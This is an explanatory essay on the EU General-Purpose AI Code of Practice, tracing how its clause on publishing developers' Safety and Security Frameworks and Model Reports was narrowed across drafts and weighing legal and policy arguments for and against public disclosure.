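# Should AI developers' safety frameworks under the EU code of practice be made public?

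## Safety frameworks, model reports and the AI Office

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It came out on 10 July 2025 and gives them a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Companies that sign the Code and build the most capable models commit to writing two kinds of safety document. A Safety and Security Framework (Framework) explains how the company decides whether the risks from its models are acceptable. A Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report) applies that procedure to one model and justifies releasing it.

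The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, receives developers' safety frameworks and model reports in full. The public receives summaries at most, and only where publishing them is necessary to assess or mitigate the risks. People disagree about whether researchers, journalists and those who bear the risks should also be able to read the full documents.

The answer may differ between parts of the same document. A company may have a good reason to withhold the details of how it guards its model against theft, but that reason may not apply to its forecast of when its models will become more dangerous. So it matters what the documents contain and what the law already requires.

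### Which models, and which duties

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) imposes some duties on every company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market (a "provider"), and heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

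The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's current text. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this once training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, so the notice can arrive before training ends. When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model is an exception.

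Article 55 then adds four duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The Framework and the Model Report both come from the Code, as does the provision on making them public. The article mentions neither document and imposes no duty to publish anything.

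### What a signature changes

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third concerns only providers of models with systemic risk. Under Article 55(2), these providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. Meeting one creates a legal presumption of compliance, which signing the Code does not. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, drafted by the independent experts Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Standards are unlikely to replace the Code soon. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission had not yet requested any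 for general-purpose models.

The benefit of signing the Code is mostly practical. The European Commission has committed to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show the Commission by other adequate means that it meets them.

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It must show in other ways that it complies on transparency and copyright, but its commitments on Frameworks and Model Reports are the same as the other signatories'. Meta declined to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose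 AI Code of Practice*. None of the four is on the Commission's list. The figure of 21 overstates the reach of the safety chapter, which the Commission describes as relevant only to a small number of providers.

### What a Framework contains

A Framework is a standing policy. Most of what makes it interesting to outsiders lies in the rules for deciding when a risk is acceptable, which the company writes itself. For each systemic risk it identifies, the company normally defines tiers: measurable levels, expressed in terms of what a model can do, with at least one level that the model has not yet reached. Tiers are compulsory for four risks:

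- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

In an invented example, one tier for biological risk might cover models that can explain published laboratory methods to a novice, and the next might cover models that can coach the novice past the mistakes that usually make such attempts fail. Under Measure 1.1 of the Code, the company outlines which safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also justify why its criteria keep the risk acceptable, and apply them with a safety margin that allows for flawed tests and failed safeguards.

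The Code does not set its own threshold here. Two signatories could set quite different thresholds and both follow Measure 1.1, if each could justify its choice. Anyone who wants to know how much risk a company tolerates therefore has to read its Framework.

The company must also forecast when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must include its assumptions and uncertainties. The Framework also covers whether, and by what process, governments or other external actors influence decisions to develop, release or use a model. The rest covers who in the company is responsible for which risks, at what points in development the company runs quick tests, and how it revises the Framework.

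The code of practice requires a company to assess, at least every 12 months after a release, whether its Framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. The assessment must cover any instances of non-adherence and the reasons for them (Samwald et al.).

### What a Model Report contains

The Model Report under Commitment 7 is longer and more technical. Its main parts are a detailed argument that the model's risks are acceptable, the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would no longer hold, and an account of how the company decided to go ahead.

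In the model report, the company describes the model, its training and its intended behaviour, including the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before any user input). It gives its risk estimates and all relevant test results, and compares the risks with safeguards in place to the risks when testers draw out everything the model can do. It supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results independently. It also includes reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. If no outside evaluator took part, the company has to justify that.

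Some of the report's contents are sensitive. It lists every security measure and the kinds of attacker the measures are meant to withstand. It also outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. It may describe new training techniques or scaling laws (regularities that predict how performance grows with computing power or data) if these change the overall risk landscape.

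A company must update a model's report when something materially undermines its argument for releasing the model. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

### Documents that resemble them

Developers already publish a similar document, called a model card or system card, when they release a new model. It describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Developers write model cards for the public, whereas a Model Report is written for a regulator and follows the Code's list of contents. The two can overlap heavily. A signatory may even submit its Model Report to the AI Office through a public link, so a company can publish the whole report if it wants to.

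The technical documentation in the Transparency chapter describes the model and how the provider made it, but does not cover the case for releasing it. Providers fill in a standard form on the model's licence, architecture, training method, data sources and energy use. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk. The AI Office can ask to see the form. Companies that build products on the model should receive the parts they need within 14 days, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The chapter encourages providers to publish the documentation but does not require it.

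The AI Act requires every provider to publish one document, a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office (Article 53(1)(d)). The legislators could have written a similar duty for safety assessments, but they did not.

### A worked timetable

Suppose a provider with no Framework yet notifies the Commission on a Monday (day 0) and releases its model on a Friday (day 60). Ignoring public holidays, the deadlines are as follows.

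| Day | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provider notifies the Commission |
| 28 | Last day for the provider to confirm its Framework |
| 35 | Last day to give the AI Office the unredacted Framework |
| 60 | Release; the AI Office must have the Model Report |
| 81 | Last day for the full Model Report, if the provider qualifies for a delay |

Under Measure 1.1, the provider must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notification (day 28) and at least two weeks before release (day 46), so the deadline is day 28. If the release were on day 35, the deadline would be day 21. To confirm the Framework is to obtain the approvals it needs under the company's own governance procedures. The provider then has five business days under Measure 1.4 to give the AI Office access.

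The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market. Under Measure 7.7 it too must be unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. A provider can postpone the full report by up to 15 business days, but only if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and the provider sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the risk landscape, but it need not include the test results, the samples or the outside evaluations. For up to three weeks after release, the AI Office may therefore have the company's reasons for going ahead without most of the supporting evidence.

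The AI Office does not have to approve anything at any point in this timetable. The provider judges whether the risk is acceptable, and it can release the model on the day the report arrives.

### What the AI Office must keep confidential

Once the AI Office holds these documents, Article 78 of the Act governs what it may do with them. The Commission, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, must respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in doing so. In particular, they must protect intellectual property and trade secrets, the effectiveness of investigations and audits, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information. The protection of trade secrets has exceptions, taken from the EU's trade secrets directive, such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities may request only data they strictly need, and they must secure it and delete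 it when they no longer need it. They can still issue warnings, and they can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under a suitable agreement.

Article 78 binds the people who receive the information, so a company remains free to publish its own Framework. The article is therefore a weak objection to a rule that providers should publish. But it explains why publication would normally have to come from them, since an official who found a worrying passage in a Model Report could not simply post it online.

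### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models have applied since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that day.

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can now demand documents and further information from a provider. If these do not settle whether the provider complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also request access to the source code. It can ask a provider to mitigate a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

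Article 101 allows fines for infringing the Act or obstructing the Commission, but does not list a breach of the Code as a ground. A signatory that failed to publish a summary would probably face questions about its adherence to the Code well before it faced a fine. To fine the signatory, the Commission would have to show that the company had also infringed the Act.

Shortly before these powers began, Parliament and Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which has been in force since 27 July. Most of the changes concern AI systems, the products that companies build on models. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the duties in Article 55, the confidentiality rule in Article 78 and the enforcement powers over models are unchanged.

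One change in the amendment does affect the Code, because it deletes the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by a formal legal act and give it "general validity" across the EU. According to Recital 41, codes do not strictly need such approval because they have limited legal effect and carry no presumption of conformity. Providers can continue to rely on a code that has been assessed as adequate, as this one has. The Commission can still impose common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate, but it can no longer give the Code's publication clause wider force by approving the existing text.

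The amendments also require more openness about enforcement for AI systems than for models. Under a new Article 75d, the AI Office must publish any decision finding that an AI system under its supervision breaks the Act, with the company's name and any penalty. The articles on enforcement against model providers contain no matching duty. Article 101 provides only that information on fines goes to the AI Board, the committee of member-state representatives, "as appropriate".

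## What the code says about publication, from first draft to final text

Thirteen independent experts, serving as Chairs and Vice-Chairs, wrote four versions of the Code between November 2024 and July 2025. Each revision weakened at least one aspect of the clause on publishing Frameworks and Model Reports.

### The four versions

The strictest version was Measure 22 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, under which companies would have published both documents and could have redacted only certain passages. The same experts followed it with the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and the final text.

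| Version | What companies publish | When | On what condition | What they may remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 (Measure 22) | The Framework and the Model Reports | No deadline | None | Anything that would substantially increase systemic risk; sensitive commercial information, if the harm of revealing it outweighs the benefit to society |
| Second draft, December 2024 (Commitment 21) | The Framework, and either the Model Reports or similar documents such as model cards | Framework: within 15 working days of sending it to the AI Office. Model Report or model card: within five days of release in the EU | None | As in the first draft |
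| Third draft, March 2025 (Measure II.16.1) | The Framework, and either the Model Reports or documents that summarise them | After the AI Office has the Framework; after the model's release | Where necessary for assessing and mitigating systemic risks | As in the first draft |
| Final text, July 2025 (Measure 10.2) | Summaries of the Framework and the Model Reports | No deadline | If and insofar as necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risks; similarly safe or safer models are exempt | Anything that would undermine safety or security measures; sensitive commercial information |

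The first draft required a company to have a good reason to withhold a passage, but the final text allows the company to withhold it unless there is a good reason to publish it.

In notes to the first draft, the experts expressed doubts about the clause. They asked what kinds of publicity would increase systemic risk instead of helping others to reduce it, and how much work publication would be for companies that already published model cards.

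According to the experts' note in the second draft, providers objected that publishing Model Reports was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. In response, the experts accepted a model card instead. They also described the redaction of commercial information as a concession, although the first draft had already allowed it on the same terms.

The second draft added deadlines as "potential" key performance indicators (measurable tests of whether a company was keeping a commitment). The third draft dropped the indicators on every subject, so the removal of the deadlines does not show that anyone objected to them in particular.

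The condition that publication must be necessary also dates from the third draft, four months before the public dispute about the clause. In a note in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the experts explain the condition as a way "to better align with the AI Act" and acknowledge that companies commonly published such documents anyway. The purposes of publication in Measure II.16.1 were still broad. Companies were to release information that could improve public knowledge of the risks, society's resilience to them, or the chance of detecting them.

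The final text narrowed the clause further in four ways:

- A summary of the Framework is enough, where the third draft expected the Framework itself with redactions.
- The public summary of a Model Report no longer has to explain how the company assessed the risks or why it decided to release the model.
- A company no longer has to weigh commercial sensitivity against the benefit to society.
- Similarly safe or safer models are exempt.

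The final clause is wider in one respect. It expressly covers updates to Model Reports, whereas the third draft mentioned updates only for Frameworks.

### The dispute of July 2025

On 3 July 2025, a week before the Code came out, participants in the drafting saw a presentation of the main changes at an online plenary. The next day, six organisations and four individuals sent the Commission and the experts an open letter, which appears in the European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* (2025). They objected to "the deletion of public transparency provisions" and asked for the wording of the second or third draft to be restored. They wrote that they had been told the provisions had no legal basis in the AI Act, and they disputed this.

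Members of the European Parliament from several parties then sent the Commission written questions. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*, reported on 9 July that they complained of a "last-minute removal" of key parts of the Code, including public transparency. The Code came out the next day and included Measure 10.2.

The drafters may have deleted the clause and restored it within a week, or they may only have narrowed it. The letter suggests a deletion, since a provision with no legal basis would normally be removed entirely. But it was written in response to a presentation and does not quote the new wording. MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025), a news summary of the same letter, describes the transparency measures in the final version as "limited".

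A change in the Code's structure might explain the confusion. The third draft had a separate commitment called "Public transparency". The final text reduces it to one measure under a commitment on "additional documentation and transparency". Someone who saw only a list of the new commitments could easily have concluded that the clause was gone. It therefore seems more likely that the clause was narrowed than deleted, but only the text as it stood on 3 July could show which happened.

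It is also unclear who had read that text. About 1,000 stakeholders took part in the drafting, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), and they could comment on the third draft in writing. For the final version, the letter mentions only the presentation. The members of parliament may have relied on the same presentation or on people who attended it. How the Commission answered their questions is unclear too. The critics got a publication clause, but it was weaker than the one in either of the drafts they had asked for.

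The Chairs and Vice-Chairs responsible for the safety chapter issued a statement on the day of publication, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world and wrote that it had involved "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". They did not mention the publication clause, so we can only guess whether they had it in mind.

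Much of the statement concerns what the Commission should do next. The Chairs wanted it to review and update the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and the AI Office to issue continuing guidance on how to comply. Either an update or guidance could answer the questions that Measure 10.2 leaves open.

### Measure 10.2, phrase by phrase

Companies publish "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The "if" determines whether they publish anything, and "insofar as" determines how much. But the measure does not specify who does the assessing.

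On a narrow reading, only the company's own work counts as risk assessment. The Code's glossary defines systemic risk assessment as identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable, and the Code makes the company responsible for all three. A company hardly ever needs to publish anything to assess its own model, so on this reading the clause would almost never apply.

On a wider reading, publication can also be necessary because other people could use the information. For instance, an outside researcher might find a flaw in a test, or a health authority might prepare for a risk it had not known about. The text that Samwald and colleagues drafted fits this reading better. Its glossary counts the commitment that contains Measure 10.2 among the "governance mitigations" for systemic risk, which suggests that publication can itself reduce risk. Under Recital (i), signatories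 should interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The exemption for safer models would also make little sense if the duty almost never applied.

The phrase "summarised version" gives companies a lot of discretion over what to publish. The summary of a Model Report must at least describe, at a high level, the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in place. The code sets no minimum content for the summary of a Framework, so a company could leave out even its risk tiers.

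Companies can remove material on two grounds, one of which is to avoid undermining safety or security measures. For example, a detailed account of how a filter recognises dangerous requests could help people get past it. The earlier drafts allowed such a redaction only if publishing the passage would substantially increase systemic risk, but the final text has no such threshold.

The other ground is sensitive commercial information, which the glossary does not define. Suppose a company forecasts that within a year it will have a model that can coach a novice through making a biological weapon. The forecast matters a great deal to public health authorities, but competitors could also learn something about the company's plans from it. The first three versions would have required the company to weigh the forecast's value to the public against its commercial sensitivity, whereas Measure 10.2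 lets the company remove it for commercial sensitivity alone.

The exemption depends on a comparison with an older "safe reference model". For each systemic risk, the new model must meet three conditions:

- the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about;
- the new model scores no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences;
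- the company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

A company can skip the summary of a Model Report if that model qualifies, but it can skip the summary of its Framework only if all its models qualify.

Any model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as the reference if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Such a model may never have had a Model Report, so it is possible that neither the new model nor its reference has a public summary. This matters little for the most advanced models, because a model that clearly outperforms its reference on the relevant benchmarks does not normally qualify. If the reference model later loses its safe status, the company has six months to find another or to follow the Code in full.

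Measure 10.2 also sets no deadline for publication, although the Code sets precise deadlines for sending the documents to the AI Office. A company could publish its summary months after releasing a model without missing a deadline. The best argument against such a delay is the necessity condition, because people who need the summary to assess or mitigate a risk need it while the model is in use.

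### Who decides what is necessary

The company makes the first decision on whether to publish. It does not have to show the AI Office that it is acting in good faith before deciding not to publish, although it would have to do so before delivering a Model Report late. Measure 10.2 also gives the public no way to request a document or challenge a refusal.

The AI Office can still check the decision afterwards. Under Measure 10.1, companies must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, so that they can show the AI Office on request that they have followed the Code. The glossary defines publication as a form of mitigation, so a decision not to publish arguably belongs in that record, and the AI Office could ask for the reasons.

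It could also issue guidance on what "necessary" means, because signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with any guidance from the AI Office. That would be quicker than rewriting the clause and would apply to every signatory.

### A provider that relies on the AI Office

A provider that publishes nothing might argue that a public summary is unnecessary because the AI Office already has the full documents and the power to investigate.

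Every signatory could make the same argument, since they all send their documents to the AI Office. If it were correct, Measure 10.2 would never require anything. The argument also works only if the AI Office can find the serious flaws without outside help, and the Chairs were not confident of that in July 2025. In their statement, they backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and worried that the office lacked the capacity to follow developments at the frontier. Its resources may have changed since then, but even a well-staffed regulator can miss things that outside specialists would notice.

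A provider that has already published a detailed model card with the test results and safeguards could reasonably argue that the card serves as its summary and that it doesn't need to write another.

### A loosened threshold

Suppose a company used to require its strongest safeguards once a model could help a novice with most steps of making a weapon, and now requires them only once the model can help with every step. Under Measure 1.3, the new version of the Framework must include a changelog that describes what changed and why, with a version number and a date. The AI Office receives all of this, but the public summary gives the new threshold without mentioning the old one.

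It is debatable whether the company has broken Measure 10.2. The measure covers updates, and anyone assessing the company's approach to risk would want to know that it has become more permissive. It would also be hard to justify removing the change on either of the permitted grounds, since disclosing it would give an attacker little help and usually reveal no trade secret. But the company may not need a ground for removal, because any summary leaves things out and the Code does not list what a Framework summary must contain.

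A reader could still discover the change by comparing the old and new summaries, if both gave the threshold and the old one remained available, but would not learn the company's reasons. The comparison would have been much easier under the third draft, because companies were expected to publish each new version of the Framework itself, with any necessary redactions.

The better reading of Measure 10.2 is that if a company loosens a threshold, the summary should disclose the change and the reason for it, but the wording is vague enough for a company to disagree.

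### A model that stays inside the company

Some models never reach customers. A company might use one internally to write code or help develop its next model. The Model Report is due when a company places a model on the market, so an internal model may have no report to summarise.

In the second draft of the code, the experts accepted that companies may train some models purely for internal purposes. They did not require a company to notify the AI Office of a model it had strong reason to believe it would not put on the EU market. In the third draft, they asked companies to consider notifying the AI Office when they put such a model to significant internal use, but left open whether that use could legally count as placing the model on the market. They did not propose telling the public about these models in either draft.

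The Framework covers more than the Model Report, because it must take into account the models a company is developing or using as well as those it sells. The glossary's definition of "use" includes use by the company itself, so a public summary of the Framework could explain how the company handles internal models.

A powerful internal model could also prevent a company from claiming the exemption for its Framework, because the exemption requires all the company's models to be similarly safe or safer, and the wording is not limited to models on the market. The company might reply that the AI Act covers only models on the EU market, so "all" should mean all of those.

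The AI Office might learn about an internal model when the company releases another model, because the six-month development plan in the released model's Model Report must cover any use of other AI models. Measure 10.2 does not require the public summary to include this plan, so the public could read the company's general rules for internal models without learning that a particular model exists.

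## The arguments for and against requiring publication

The case for making companies publish their Frameworks and Model Reports depends on three claims: that the AI Act allows the Code to include such a commitment, that public readers can reduce risks in ways the AI Office cannot alone, and that publishing adds little burden once a company has written the documents.

Civil society groups made all three claims in the July 2025 open letter. Its backers were two AI safety organisations (SaferAI and CeSIA), two think tanks (Pour Demain and The Future Society), the Centre for AI & Digital Humanism, the European Writers' Council and four individuals. Companies and trade associations disputed the claims about law and cost but wrote much less about what readers could contribute.

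### Does the AI Act leave room for it?

The groups were replying to a remark at the online plenary on the final text that the provisions on public transparency had no legal basis in the AI Act. Their letter is the only known record of the remark, and it does not include the reasoning. They addressed the letter to both the Commission and the experts who drafted the Code, so it is not certain whose view the remark expressed.

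A court would very probably conclude that the AI Act does not oblige anyone to publish a Framework. Article 55 does not mention publication, whereas Article 53 requires a public summary of training content, so the legislators knew how to require publication when they wanted it. They had also done so in the Digital Services Act of 2022, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires the largest platforms to publish their risk assessments.

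That leaves open whether a voluntary code can ask for more than the Act does. The Act's duty to publish a training summary is weak evidence that it can't. According to Recital 107, the summary is meant to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest enforce their rights. Legislators could have wanted that summary from every provider and still left the publication of safety documents to a code.

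The groups cited four provisions, three of which give them little support. Article 1 sets out the Act's purpose, and they quoted its words on trustworthy AI and on protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. They left out two other aims in the same sentence, which the University of Potsdam's *Die Bestimmungen der KI-VO (EU) 2024/1689 und die jeweils zugehörigen Erwägungsgründe* (2025) gives in full in German. Those aims are improving the internal market and supporting innovation, so a company opposed to publication could cite Article 1 just as easily.

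Article 95(2) concerns codes of conduct, through which companies voluntarily apply extra requirements to AI systems. The General-Purpose AI Code is instead a code of practice for models under Article 56. The groups relied on Article 95 because it mentions AI literacy and the EU's ethical guidelines, but it does not require a code of practice to include either.

Article 169 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU commits the EU to promoting consumers' right to information. It puts no duty on companies, but it would be a reason for legislators to add a publication duty to the AI Act.

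The groups had a stronger argument under Article 56(2)(d). Under Article 56(2), codes of practice should cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and point (d) adds measures for assessing and managing systemic risks, "including the documentation thereof". This wording does not require publication, since a company can document its decisions thoroughly and show them only to a regulator. But "at least" makes the listed obligations a minimum, and the article sets no maximum.

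CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argued in the Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code* that a code going beyond the Act would put companies that sign it at a disadvantage to those that do not. Meta gave a similar reason for refusing to sign, according to The Star's *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025), though its statement did not single out publication. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, quotes a description of the Code as guidance on existing obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens".

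This objection is fair when applied to commitments unrelated to the Act's duties. But Article 55 already requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so if publication helps people do that, a commitment to publish would be one way of carrying out an existing duty. This is a better legal argument than any the groups made from Articles 1, 95 or 169. It also fits the final text, where the necessity condition in Measure 10.2 closely follows the wording of Article 55.

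The European Commission and the AI Board have since confirmed that the Code is adequate, including its publication clause, Measure 10.2. The Commission can therefore hardly argue that every publication clause lacks a legal basis. It could still object to an unconditional one, which would make companies publish even when doing so made nobody safer. But the drafters could have decided for all companies that publishing a Framework is normally necessary, instead of leaving each company to decide for itself.

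Some of the people who negotiated the Act saw no conflict between it and public transparency. *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Andrews) reports that Brando Benifei, who co-led the negotiations for the European Parliament, was among the members who objected to the changes. His objection is useful evidence of what one negotiator intended, but it carries little legal weight because the member states' governments also had to agree to the text.

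### The proportionality argument

Much of the letter is about proportionality. In EU law, this means asking whether a measure suits its aim, whether something less restrictive would work as well, and whether the burden is excessive. The groups answered that publication helps people identify and manage risks, that no less restrictive measure would inform the people exposed to those risks, and that the benefits far outweigh the burden.

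This argument does not answer the remark about legal basis. Proportionality limits how the authorities use the powers the law has given them but does not give them new ones, so a proportionate measure can still lack a legal basis. The argument better supports the claim that publication is good policy, which depends on what readers would do with the documents and on the drawbacks of publishing them.

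### What public readers can add

Systemic risks fall largely on people who never agreed to them. The groups argued that if the public knew about these risks, people could find flaws in a company's risk assessment sooner, develop their own safeguards and prepare defences.

Publication lets outsiders prepare defences, and a regulator would find this benefit the hardest to replace. Suppose a Model Report shows that a new model can help novices order the genetic material for a dangerous virus without raising suspicion. If the report were public, companies that sell such material could tighten their checks on customers within days. If only the AI Office had it, its staff would have to realise that these companies needed to know, find them, and work out how much the Act's confidentiality rules allowed the Office to share.

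The AI Office is better placed to find flaws in a particular report than an outsider who has only a redacted version. It has the full text and can test the model itself. It can also draw on the scientific panel, whose independent experts can ask the Commission to request information from a provider.

Outsiders outnumber the regulator's staff, and if they could read the frameworks, they could also judge whether the regulator is doing its job. The Act does not require the Commission to publish its enforcement decisions against model providers. If the providers' safety documents are secret too, nobody outside can tell whether the AI Office overlooked a serious problem or found it and did nothing.

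Some of the decisions in these documents are also not purely technical. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request during tests of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, as if the model could have done the task. This makes OpenAI less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but more likely to overestimate what the model can do. Martino Lena considers the choice defensible, but is concerned that the company presents it as a matter of method when it is a decision about which mistake would be worse.

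Martino Lena argues that giving the regulator more access, as Hungary has proposed doing by placing EU safety teams inside AI companies, would not solve this, because the AI Office would still be judging companies largely by definitions they wrote themselves. She would have the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which such judgements arise, and providers would record their decisions against it. That would make companies easier to compare than free-form reports do, without requiring them to publish everything. Still, she could criticise OpenAI's choice only because the company had published it.

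Public documents also let outsiders compare companies. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the commitments and practices of leading AI companies with the safety measures in the code's third draft. The AI Office could make the same comparison with better information, but it could not freely publish the confidential passages that supported its conclusions.

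A published commitment is also harder to abandon quietly. If a company has publicly said that it will not release a model above a certain threshold, employees, customers and competitors can notice when it does. The effect depends on whether anyone reacts. The groups gave no example of an outside reader finding a flaw that a company then corrected, so their case for public scrutiny is plausible but has little direct evidence.

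Two other organisations called for more openness without specifically asking companies to publish their Frameworks. In *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, criticised the third draft for no longer encouraging larger companies to share their evaluations, and wanted more public disclosure of the technical documentation. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil society group, complained in comments on the same draft that most information about data, models and governance had become optional.

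### Access on request and vetted researchers

The groups were willing to accept less than automatic publication. They wrote that companies should at least provide the documents to anyone who asks. They thought this would affect companies in much the same way as automatic publication, since people could publicly discuss the documents they received.

They were probably right, which makes disclosure on request a poor compromise. Companies would still have to redact each document before handing it over, so they would save little work. Readers would have to know that a document existed, ask every company separately and wait for an answer. Under a 2001 law, people in the EU can already ask the Commission for documents it holds, including those it received from companies. But the Commission can refuse to protect commercial interests or investigations, unless there is an overriding public interest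 in disclosure. It would probably withhold much of a Model Report.

Giving vetted researchers access to unredacted reports would be a better way to find flaws than publishing redacted ones. Under the Digital Services Act, approved researchers can obtain data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks if they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. A similar scheme for AI could let a biologist read the full results of a test and check whether they support the company's conclusion.

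Vetted access would not help a health authority that was never told about a risk, or an employee who wants to know what the company has promised. It would therefore work best for the sensitive parts of a Model Report, with the rest published.

### Who objected to publication

The groups argued that publication adds little burden because a company has already written the documents for the AI Office. Google disagreed most directly. Its two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, written about the second draft, called the public transparency requirements "excessive" and said they created security risks and went beyond the AI Act. Google's German subsidiary sent the paper to Germany's finance ministry in February 2025, according to the German parliament's register of lobbyists (*Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung*,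 2025).

Google also filed a milder joint paper by several unnamed providers, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*. The providers wrote that "aspects" of the publication commitment fell outside the Act and raised concerns about confidentiality and security. They asked the drafters to remove the aspects that had no tangible safety benefit, which implies they could accept the others.

In two papers in the same register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft objected to the level of detail in the technical documentation, such as how a model's architecture differs from standard designs. That documentation goes to regulators and, in part, to companies that build on the model. Microsoft did not object in either paper to publishing Frameworks or Model Reports. The two papers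 may not give its whole position, because the register entry, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), lists a longer paper that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent on the same day as the first.

Trade associations mostly made general complaints or focused on other documents:

- CCIA Europe (2024) warned that the second draft would endanger trade secrets and the security of models, without naming the publication clause.
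- Eight industry groups from Central and Eastern Europe listed eleven concerns about the third draft in a paper issued with *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025). They objected to the detail in the public summary of training data, but did not mention publishing Frameworks.
- The Software & Information Industry Association favoured model cards and cautioned against rigid transparency rules that might expose trade secrets or security weaknesses, according to SIIA.
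- ACT, an association of app developers, did address the clause. In its reply to the drafters' survey on the first draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it asked them to accept a published model card as compliance.

### Trade secrets and help for attackers

Under the EU's trade secrets directive, information is a trade secret only if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A new training technique could easily qualify, as could a plan for the next six months of development. The level of danger at which a company would stop a release seems much less likely to qualify, because it is hard to see how the company would profit from keeping it secret.

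CCIA wanted the Code to state that transparency requirements could not override trade secrets. The final text may protect companies even more, because they can remove any "sensitive commercial information", whether or not it is a trade secret. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, welcomed the improved protection, as Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reported. Google still warned when it signed the Code that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe. Measure 10.2 gives Google little reason to worry, because the company makes the first decision about what to remove.

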